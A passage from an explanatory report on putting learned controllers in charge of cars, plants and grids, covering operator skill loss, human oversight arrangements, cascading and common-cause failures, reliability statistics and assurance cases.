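After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. It also phased out the delay, let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the impact of a collision, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The changes to the car matter more in the final second before a collision, when even an attentive operator can do little.

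### AI advice in control rooms

Control rooms often give operators more time to respond than cars give drivers, and recent experiments there are more encouraging. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people deal with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Only one of the two groups had an AI that detected the problem and recommended a procedure with specific values. The researchers recorded participants' eye movements, smartwatch data, actions and questionnaire answers. They report that the AI reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation.

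Abbas and colleagues also cite an experiment with 32 graduate students, whose backgrounds resembled those of new nuclear plant operators. Software that helped them choose the right emergency procedure reduced errors and decision time by 25% each and raised accuracy by 18%.

These results count against Bainbridge's claim that people who follow advice respond more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves. But that claim applies to people who are able to work out the actions, and the students were beginners. The improvements also came while the software was available, and a short experiment cannot reproduce Bainbridge's main concern, which is an operator who has relied on such software for years and then has to manage without it.

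Abbas and colleagues propose a later version that would intervene when it predicts that the operator is likely to fail. This could help an operator overwhelmed by alarms, but it would also take control away in the situations where operators most need experience.

### When the AI makes the daily adjustments

Resilience engineers object to judging operators mainly by their failures in emergencies. No procedure fits every situation, so operators constantly make small corrections, which resilience engineers consider a large part of why most days pass without an accident. Successful corrections leave no record, but one that an operator fails to make can end up in an accident report.

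Bainbridge partly agreed, finding it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) argues that the specialists who try to fix such problems create an irony of their own, because their usual remedies of training, procedures, design and automation can worsen a problem they were meant to reduce. For example, Uber's tablet simplified one task, which led the company to remove the second operator.

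If this view is right, a learned controller can reduce safety even while it works perfectly, because it makes the corrections that people would otherwise learn from. At Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, or roughly 35,000 times in a full year. Each adjustment was a chance to see how the column reacted to the weather and to notice if something had changed. Staff who did this for years may remember much of what they learned, but people hired since 2022 have had far less chance to learn it.

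Automating routine work also has benefits. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The autopilot had probably freed them to think about the larger problem. Operators lose this advantage when the automation itself fails.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If operators at Yokkaichi ran the column by hand for one hour in eight and used as much steam as before during that hour, the reported steam saving would fall only from 40% to 35%. However, they would mostly practise handling ordinary conditions. Practising for rare faults requires a simulator, and since simulators can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, Bainbridge also recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies.

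The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC advises owners to involve operators in critical decisions, partly to keep them in practice for emergencies. It also warns that operators may not be able to help, because problems can escalate unnoticed and heavy reliance on AI can erode their manual skills. Both warnings are consistent with Bainbridge's argument, so an owner who counts on human intervention has to pay for practice and confirm that operators would have time to intervene.

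The agencies also advise training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses. Such checks might have exposed the attack at Natanz.

### Approval, veto and remote help

Engineers commonly describe a person who approves actions as "in the loop" and one who supervises as "on the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that these phrases reveal little about who actually controls what. Knowing how much time the person has to act and what happens if they do nothing is more informative.

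| Arrangement | Time for the person | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | As long as the process can wait | The AI's proposal has no effect |
| Supervising with a veto | From the first visible sign of trouble until recovery is impossible | The AI's action goes ahead |
| Remote help for a fleet | As long as the vehicle can safely stand still | The vehicle stays where it is |

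Grid operators already use the first arrangement. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a transmission grid's control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and they decide which to carry out. If the tool fails, they still have the authority to act, and probably the skill, because they have kept making the decisions. However, Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

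A veto suits processes that change too fast for an operator to approve each action but slowly enough for the operator to see a problem developing. The column at Yokkaichi meets this condition, but the car in Tempe did not. A safety filter can give the operator more time to work out what is wrong by keeping the process further from its limits.

Another option is to let the operator set priorities while the automation handles individual actions. Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation*, designed such a system for grid inverters. An adaptive controller, which continually adjusts its own constants, regulates the voltage. After a fault or attack, the operator estimates how much of the inverter's capacity remains and chooses a number μ that sets how much of it to hold in reserve. When the controller requests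 more power than a soft limit allows, the system reduces the command to

command = (request + μ × soft limit) / (1 + μ)

In their simulation, the inverter's physical limit is 0.7 times a reference power and the soft limit is about 0.6. If the controller requests 0.8, a μ of 1.2 reduces the command to 0.69, and a μ of 10 reduces it to 0.62. The higher μ keeps more power in reserve but allows the voltage to move further from its target.

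The simulated inverter lost half its capacity after 100 seconds and more after 150, and demand rose after 200. The operator raised μ from 1.2 to 10 at the second loss, and the voltage stayed within its permitted range. With a conventional fault-tolerant controller, the voltage fell below 90% of its nominal value. But no humans took part. The simulated operator recognised each loss immediately and chose suitable values, which is the step that Bainbridge's argument and the driving studies give most reason to doubt.

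The design is also sensitive to the operator's mistakes. If the request rose to 1.0, μ would have to be at least 3 to keep the command within the physical limit, and Dehghani and colleagues show that a less accurate estimate of the damage calls for a higher μ. To guard against bad estimates, they weight the operator's estimate by experience and past results, and average it with the assumption that nothing is wrong. If an operator with a weight of 0.6 correctly reports that 50% of the capacity remains, the controller assumes 70%. Where faults are rare, few operators will have had the chance to earn a high weight, so the controller would discount even a correct warning.

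A remote worker assisting a driverless car has time to look and think, provided that the car can stop safely by itself. The worker can still make a mistake, as one in Austin did by giving the wrong answer about a school bus.

One team can serve many cars because they seldom need help at the same moment. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's California fleet averaged about one assisted stop every 49 seconds. If each stop took a minute of a worker's time, fewer than two workers would be busy on average. But if 200 cars needed help at once, ten workers would take 20 minutes to help them all. A blackout that knocks out a city's traffic lights can cause such a surge.

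## How do failures spread between AI-operated systems and the services they depend on?

San Francisco had such a surge on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut the power, driverless cars stalled at the dark traffic lights, and some blocked firefighters on their way to the fire.

Failures spread when one system supplies another, when systems share a design or a location, and when their controllers react to each other. Learned controllers add in particular to the risks from shared designs and from controllers reacting to each other, because a company can install one model in thousands of machines and separately trained controllers may never have interacted during training.

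### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they worked well in smaller outages. In a larger blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, which can cut cars off from remote staff completely.

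SFCTA, San Francisco's transport planning agency, reports that about 30% of the city lost power and more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, although some cars may have been counted more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

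Some robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car in isolation. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. If Koopman is right, testing one car at a time would not have revealed the problem, because staff would have quickly answered a single car's request for help.

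### Four kinds of interdependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sorted the connections between infrastructures into four kinds in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001).

| Kind | How one system affects another | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | It uses something the other produces | Traffic lights go dark without electricity |
| Cyber | It needs information that the other carries | A car needs the mobile network to reach remote staff |
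| Geographic | One local event affects both | A flood reaches a power cable and a phone line in the same tunnel |
| Logical | They affect each other in some other way, often through prices, rules or human decisions | City officials ask people to stay off the streets, and a taxi company pauses its service |

According to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security, most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber connections and pay less attention to geographic ones. Logical connections are easy to miss because they don't appear on a plan as cables and pipes do. Two learned controllers that respond to the same electricity price have a logical connection, even if their owners don't know about each other.

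### When power and communications depend on each other

Some systems depend on each other. For example, power stations need a communications network to receive commands, and the network needs electricity. Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009).

In the simplest model, each power station is paired with one node in the communications network, and neither works without the other. Each must also stay connected to the main part of its own network. When some stations fail, their paired communications nodes fail too. This cuts other communications nodes off from the main part of their network, so the stations that rely on those nodes also fail. Failures pass back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

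Suppose both networks are very large, with random links. If each node has *k* links on average and a fraction *p* of the stations survives the first failure, the fraction *P* still working at the end satisfies

P = p (1 − e^(−kP))²

The bracket is the chance that a node has a link to the working part of its network. It is squared because the node's partner needs such a link too. In a single network, which has no partners, the bracket is not squared. With four links per node, the results are:

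| Nodes lost at first | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | None |

The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that a single network shrinks gradually as it loses nodes, but two dependent networks can collapse abruptly. An operator who had seen the pair survive a 38% loss would have little reason to expect that one more percentage point would destroy it. Highly connected hubs help a single network survive random failures, but they make dependent networks more vulnerable because a hub can fail when a poorly connected node it depends on fails.

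The model is too abstract to predict blackouts on a real grid. It treats a station as working whenever it has a partner and a connected path, but the power flowing through each line also has to stay within that line's limit. A failed line can therefore overload another one far away, even if everything is still connected. The model exaggerates other dangers, because real communications equipment often has batteries and many power stations can run for a time without instructions. For example, the Polish wind and solar farms that lost contact with grid companies in December 2025 kept generating. The 39% in the table therefore doesn't show where a real grid would fail, but the sudden collapse in the model is a good reason not to judge a system's safety from the smaller failures it has survived.

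### Data centres that left the grid together

Failures can also spread between systems when all their automatic rules work correctly. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains what followed in its *Incident Review*.

Automatic equipment disconnects a faulty line and then tries to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect caused another. Six faults occurred in 82 seconds, each lowering the local voltage for at most 66 milliseconds. Equipment at many data centres counted these dips. A typical setting switches the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and keeps it there until staff reconnect it by hand.

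At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, spread over roughly 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, according to Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*. Reconnecting a line to restore power and disconnecting computers from an unstable supply to protect them are both sensible. The problem arose because the two happened together and so many sites used similar settings.

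Utility Dive reports a second event of about 1,500 MW in 2025, and a much larger one followed on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes how about 3,800 MW moved to backup power after another line fault. Badly tightened bolts had apparently let a connection overheat until a conductor pulled free. The first wave took 2,970 MW off the grid. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, which the grid operator, PJM, says set off a second wave of 1,099 MW 67 seconds after the first. Reconnecting the faulty line may also have contributed. According to a preliminary timeline from Dominion, the local utility, automatic equipment reconnected it from both ends in the 15 seconds before the second wave.

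The surplus power raised the grid's frequency to 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. Neither event caused a blackout, but the amount of demand lost at once more than doubled in two years.

No learned controller caused these events, but they matter for learned controllers because identical settings at dozens of sites were enough to turn one small fault into a large one. Copying a neural network to dozens of sites also gives them identical settings, but many more of them, and no engineer can read those settings the way they can read a counter set to three.

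### Outages close together

A run of failures can look like a cascade without being one. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the outages of one week in November 2026:

- On 11 November, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed worldwide.
- On 13 November, a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years.
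- On 16 November, a software bug delayed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines had a separate outage.
- On 17 November, an internal update disrupted Apple's services, Marriott's website and app had sign-in problems, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost a network it uses for classified messages.

The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage, which it blamed partly on a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer.

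AI may have contributed indirectly to one of the outages. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's systems had failed to restart properly after this patching. Urgent patches can lead to outages around the same time at organisations that share no equipment, because they all change their software in the same few weeks. This is a reason to expect more clusters of outages, but it does not explain the current cluster.

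### Two copies of one model

Engineers add a backup because two pieces of equipment should rarely fail together. How rarely depends on common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent components. Suppose that each of two channels fails with probability *p* when needed, and that a fraction β of those failures come from a cause that affects both. The chance that both fail is about

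βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. If each channel fails once in 100 demands, the results are:

| Failures with a shared cause | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 demands |
| 1% | 5,050 demands |
| 10% | 925 demands |
| 50% | 199 demands |
| 95% | 105 demands |

If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, both channels fail together about eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a third channel exposed to the same causes hardly helps, since all three would still fail together about once in 1,000 demands.

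Two copies of one neural network belong near the bottom of the table, because the second copy protects mainly against broken hardware. Copies in different places receive different inputs, but similar situations can still make them all fail. The Associated Press reports that when three Waymo cars entered the same freeway construction zone in November 2026, California's regulator pointed to similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. If the cars there run the same software, they could have the same weakness.

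Shared causes can also make many cars fail at once without changing a fleet's average failure rate. Suppose 1,000 cars each break down one day in 1,000, so that the fleet averages one breakdown a day. If the breakdowns are independent, the daily number stays close to that average and a small crew can cope. If they all have the same cause, all 1,000 cars stop on the same day, once every three years or slightly less on average.

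On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars in Wuhan stopped at the same time. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) gives only the police's general explanation. Industry analysts suggested to TechNode (2026) that a fault in the cloud connection or the software had triggered the cars' safe stop, but investigators had not yet confirmed a cause. If the cloud connection failed, installing different driving software in half the cars would not have helped, because all the cars would have lost the same connection.

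### Controllers that were trained apart

Learned controllers that each work well alone can also cause trouble by reacting to each other. Suppose charging one household battery lowers the voltage on a street by 2% of its nominal value, and the voltage may fall by at most 5%. A controller trained alone learns that charging is safe. If three such controllers charge their batteries at once, the voltage falls by 6%.

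In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025) trained three battery controllers for a simulated low-voltage grid, each separately on data from its own electricity meter. Tested one at a time, the controllers reduced voltage swings and violations of voltage limits. When all three ran together, they sometimes charged simultaneously and pushed the voltage below its lower limit.

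The researchers then let the controllers exchange their planned actions and adjust them, which greatly reduced the violations. They also tried a fixed scaling factor between 0 and 1, which needs no communication during operation. With three batteries, the voltage stayed within limits when the factor was above about 0.5, but with six, the factor had to be below about 0.4. No single value worked for both, so a factor tuned for three batteries would have to be retuned when neighbours bought more.

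Traffic simulations show a similar problem. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 22 drivers who choose between two routes every day. When everyone used the better route, the average trip took 53.1 seconds. A single learning car soon found that route, but when ten cars learned at once, each car's best choice kept changing as the others experimented. Five of the seven learning algorithms never settled, even after thousands of simulated days, and average trips took between 67.0 and 71.8 seconds. The other two settled, with averages of 54.0 and 57.4 seconds, but did no better than the rest once the simulated human drivers could also change routes in response, when their averages rose to 72.3 and 70.1 seconds.

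Psarou and colleagues studied only two routes and 22 cars, far fewer than a real city has. They argue that companies can't yet rely on training cars in a simulator before letting them choose routes in traffic, because no simulator predicts human route choices well enough. Their result concerns delays rather than collisions, but delays can become a safety problem when they hold up an ambulance. The delays may also fall on people who don't use the cars. In *RouteRL* (2025), which simulated part of Cologne, self-driving cars arrived sooner and human drivers later. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025) proposes including the delay a car causes others in the score used to train it. Owners would then have to accept that their cars sometimes take slower routes to reduce delays for other people.

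Connections between controllers can also be stabilising. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, simulated 100 German households, half of them with an electric car that charges when electricity is cheapest. The chargers used conventional optimisation, but they pose the same problem as identical learned controllers because they all follow one price. When prices did not respond to charging, the cars charged together and the local peak in demand rose by 260%, even after allowing for the extra electricity they used. When prices rose in the hours that many cars chose, charging spread out and the peak grew by only 5%. Of the 38 earlier simulation studies Hirth reviewed, 34 omitted this feedback.

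The reassuring figure depends on electricity retailers correctly predicting how the cars will respond, and Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that retailers do not yet account for this response. It also assumes that electric cars are spread evenly across the country. If one neighbourhood buys many of them, the national price hardly changes, and the local peak returns.

### What the remedies cost

The founders of resilient control recommended local autonomy as a remedy in 2009, and it still works when the controllers are learned. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) trained neural networks to regulate voltage with full, partial or no communication between them. The networks were more accurate with more communication, but even those with none did much better than no control. Losing the communication link therefore reduces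 performance somewhat, but is usually less harmful than losing the controller.

More autonomous cars ask remote staff for help less often. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo began sending its fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could more decisively cross intersections where the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue of requests to remote staff, but it also removes a human check on the car's decisions. If the information reaches the car over the mobile network, a blackout may cut it off too.

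Islanding goes further by separating part of a system so that it can run alone. A town with its own generators can disconnect from a failing grid and keep its lights on. The main drawback is that each island needs its own reserves. Suppose four towns each rely on a 100 MW generator, and only one generator is likely to fail at a time. If the towns are connected, they can share 100 MW of spare capacity, but as separate islands they need 100 MW each, or 400 MW in total.

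Islanding can also spread the problem to other sites. When the Virginia data centres disconnected from the grid to protect themselves, the voltage rose and caused others to disconnect too. PJM is considering requirements for large sites to stay connected through brief disturbances, and NERC expects a minimum standard to take effect as part of its reliability rules in 2027. Data centre owners would have to accept the risk to their equipment from staying connected, or pay to reduce it.

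Diversity directly reduces common-cause failures. If the channel that fails once in 100 demands has a backup of a different design that fails five times as often, and the two share only 1% of the first channel's failures, both fail together about once in 1,700 demands. Two copies of the first channel that share 95% of their failures fail together about once in 105 demands. The less reliable backup therefore protects far better, because it usually fails for different reasons. But the owner has to build, test and maintain two designs, and needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Two networks trained on the same data may also share more failures than their different designs suggest.

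Staged updates limit how many machines receive a fault at once. Suppose 4,000 cars each drive 150 miles a day, and new software has a fault that appears once in 200,000 miles. If every car gets the update, the fault appears about three times a day. If only 40 cars get it, the fault first appears after about a month on average, and engineers can withdraw the software before it reaches the other cars. However, this delays every update by a month, including those that fix known dangers.

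A small first stage can't reveal faults that depend on scale. Help requests from forty cars in a blackout would not have overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff, and the setting that worked for three batteries failed for six. Even a slow release may not expose a fault in time. Microsoft had been installing its defective fix for months before the outage.

Security patches make it harder to decide how quickly to install updates. Google reported in November 2026 that attackers use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, as Grantham-Philips and colleagues note. Installing a patch on all equipment at once risks an outage like the NSA's, but spreading the installation over a month leaves most of the equipment exposed to a flaw that attackers can now find.

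## What evidence would justify putting a learned controller in charge?

A few years of testing can show that a learned controller fails less than about once a year. Showing by testing that it fails less than once in 10,000 years would take far longer than any owner can wait. For a dangerous process, engineers have to support the stronger claim with simpler surrounding equipment, whose failures they can measure, and a written argument that connects the evidence.

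### How long a failure-free test has to last

If a controller fails at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

e^(−λn)

This chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n per hour. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the failure-free hours required, and the last column converts them to years for one unit running non-stop.

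| Failure rate to show | Hours at 99% confidence | Hours at 95% confidence | Years for one unit at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 460,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 4.6 million | 3 million | 340 |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 460 million | 300 million | 34,000 |

Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They reached the same conclusion about fault-tolerant software, which combines several separately written versions.

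By 2026, the controller at Yokkaichi had been in routine use for more than four years, or about 35,000 hours. Even if one version had run all that time without a dangerous failure, the record would only show that the dangerous failure rate was below about one in 12,000 hours, or one every 16 months. That limit may be good enough for a controller that saves steam and has interlocks behind it, but it is almost nine times too high for the lowest safety level in IEC 61508.

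A fleet collects hours much faster. If 4,000 identical cars each drive 12 hours a day, they reach 300 million hours in about 17 years. Fleet size is the usual reply to *Driving to Safety*, in which Kalra and Paddock calculated for the research organisation RAND that test-driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of self-driving cars before their release. They found that 100 test cars would need about 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. In a mailing-list debate in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400 years "silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years.

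Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Jones had changed the question. Kalra and Paddock asked how to justify putting a large fleet on the road. Driving data from that fleet can show whether the cars were safe, but only after they have been deployed. If they turn out to be dangerous, members of the public will already have been harmed.

### When a good record stops counting

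The 3/n rule assumes that future inputs will follow the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a merely similar distribution is not enough. Their example is software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. Years of operating records may not include that combination, but a new site could produce it every few weeks.

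A neural network can fail under many combinations of conditions, and nobody has a list of them. Suppose a controller always fails in a certain mix of heat and low pressure that occurs for one hour in 100,000. It has a 70% chance of running for four years without encountering that mix. At another plant, where the mix occurs for one hour in 1,000, the controller fails 100 times as often. An attacker who has learned which conditions cause the failure can create them at will, and past operation is then no guide to the failure rate.

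Hidden dependencies cause similar problems. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who assured assessors that their software did not rely on satellite positioning at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Software updates shorten the record. If the 4,000 cars get new software every month, each version collects about 1.5 million hours, enough to show a rate below one in 490,000 hours at best. Earlier hours are still some evidence if the change was small, but the school bus fault came from a change in how Waymo's cars predicted other road users' intentions, which few people would have connected with school buses. A failure during testing also leads to a new version, because developers of safety-critical software must remove every fault they know of. Littlewood and Wright studied how long the next failure-free test must be after such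 a fix.

The rule also requires someone to notice every failure. Staff at the Polish heating plant blamed an attack on a contractor, so their records would have misclassified it.

### What the driverless record shows

Statistics are more useful for cars than for most plants because fleets are large and human drivers, the standard of comparison, crash fairly often. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes on surface streets, regardless of fault, with those of all human drivers in the same areas, and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most.

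| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation that treats the human crash rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. For example, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at 74% instead of 82%.

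An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate records and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, which left 64 Waymo crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The same Poisson calculation gives a reduction of about 60% to 76%.

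The results differ between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures differ because IIHS's includes many police-reported crashes that injured nobody, and Waymo's adjustment gives extra weight to the riskier districts where its cars often drive. For injury crashes in all four cities together, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's.

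The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or distracted, and people in old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference in safety. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Nobody knows how Waymo's cars compare with sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles such people drive.

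Deaths are too rare to assess separately over the miles Waymo has driven, as the company itself says. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's figure that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 1.09 per 100 million miles of US drivers. Waymo's total is just short of that, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo's data do not apply.

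The record also excludes freeways, because Waymo has driven only limited miles on them, and it omits incidents without a collision, such as a car passing a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine during a blackout. The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The miles also combine many software versions. Waymo argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and studies of automatic emergency braking also combine different manufacturers' systems. Combining versions is reasonable for judging the fleet's past performance, but it provides little evidence about how a new release will perform.

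*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that studies of crash rates for automated driving systems need the operator's mileage, so they cover only operators that publish it. The paper's method doesn't need mileage and covers every company that files crash reports, but it can compare only the types of crash, not how often they happen.

### What engineers know before the first hour

A failure-free record justifies more confidence in a controller when there were already good reasons to trust it. Strigini and Littlewood made this argument in 1993 using Bayesian inference, a method for calculating how much new evidence should change an existing belief.

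A year of operation without a failure may barely change an engineer's opinion of a controller. For example, two engineers might both believe that a controller is either good, failing once in 100 million hours, or bad, failing once in 100,000. One has seen careful design work and thinks there is a 1% chance that the controller is bad. The other has seen no such work and thinks the chance is 50%. After 10,000 hours without a failure, a little over a year, the first engineer should lower the estimate only to 0.9% and the second only to 47.5%.

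Strigini and Littlewood found the same for airliners. When a manufacturer claims less than one accident in a billion hours, the flights before certification add almost nothing to the confidence it already had. That confidence has to come from other evidence, such as analysis of the design, tests of its parts and limits on what it can do. An assurance case collects this evidence in one argument.

### An assurance case for a storage tank

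An assurance case starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, and it states the assumptions behind each step. Waymo uses an assurance case, which it calls a safety case, to decide whether its cars are ready for the road, and later checks that decision against the crash record.

In this example, the storage tank with 10-metre walls now holds a hazardous liquid, and a learned controller sets the inflow and outflow. A safety filter corrects commands that would take the level above 9 metres. If the level still reaches 9.5 metres, a float switch closes a separate inlet valve through its own wiring, with no software involved. The owner claims that the risk of overflow is low enough for the learned controller to run the tank.

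| Claim | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| **Operating range:** the controller runs the tank only at levels and inflows covered by its tests | Tests across the whole range, in simulation and then on site | Tested limit, plus judgement that the range includes every condition that matters |
| **Detection:** an alarm sounds within a minute if the tank leaves that range or the gauges disagree with the flow meters | Engineers introduce faults and time the alarm | Tested limit for those faults, judgement for all others |
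| **Safety filter:** no command that passes the filter takes the level above 9 metres | A proof, with measurements of pump speed and gauge error | Tested limit, because the proof holds only while the measurements do |
| **Fallback:** the float switch and valve fail at most once in 200 demands | 600 closures of identical valves without a failure | Probability, with 95% confidence |
| **Attack:** trusted software is running again before false commands can raise the level by a metre | Timed restarts of two minutes for the inlet controller and four for the outlet controller | Tested limit, plus judgement that the intruder cannot return at once |
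| **Operator:** someone takes over by hand within ten minutes of the alarm | Unannounced drills | Judgement, informed by the drill times |

Only the valve claim includes a probability, which is calculated the same way as for the failure-free tests, as 3/600, or 1 in 200. The attack claim uses the recovery condition from Badr and Al Maruf, which doesn't require an estimate of how likely the attack is. If an intruder can raise the level by 0.25 metres a minute through the inlet controller and 0.1 metres a minute through the outlet controller, the level can rise by at most 0.9 metres in total during the two restarts.

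If the level reaches the float switch about once a year, the tank will overflow about once in 200 years. The neural network affects how often the valve has to close, though not how reliably it closes. If an update makes the level reach the switch every week, the tank will overflow about once in four years with the same valve. A good case therefore also limits the number of activations. For example, the owner might decide to return the tank to its conventional controller after a second activation within a year and keep it there until engineers have found the cause.

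A reviewer would probably look hardest at the claims that depend on judgement. If the gauges and flow meters report through one server, a single fault or intruder could defeat the detection claim. If maintenance staff can disable the float switch from the office network, an attacker can too, and the probability no longer holds. The case also covers only overflow, so a controller that lets the wrong liquid into the tank would still satisfy every claim in the table.

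People who write an assurance case usually want to deploy the system, so they may look for evidence that supports their claims and overlook evidence that doesn't. But writing down their judgements at least gives outsiders something specific to dispute.

### What the rules require

IEC 61508 sets a maximum failure rate for a complete safety function, but it does not require anyone to demonstrate that the function's software meets that rate. It recommends development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood call this an apparent oddity, because the function cannot meet its target if the software doesn't. They think demonstrating the software's reliability should be routine, but know of very few cases where anyone has done it to an assessor's satisfaction.

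Most learned controllers on plants stay outside the safety function, as in the tank example, so the standard affects them mainly through the safety equipment that backs them up. The international report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses AI both inside and around safety functions, but as a technical report it gives guidance and sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail.

Two documents for vehicles rely on structured arguments for safety. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, including training data, and UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for a safety case from the makers of autonomous vehicles. Neither sets a maximum crash rate, so a company has to define what counts as safe enough and defend that definition.

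IEC 62443, the main series of standards for industrial cyber security, defines four levels of protection by the attacker each should withstand, from someone who causes a breach by accident to a skilled group with extensive resources. An owner can choose a level without estimating how likely such an attack is, which resembles the approach of resilient control.

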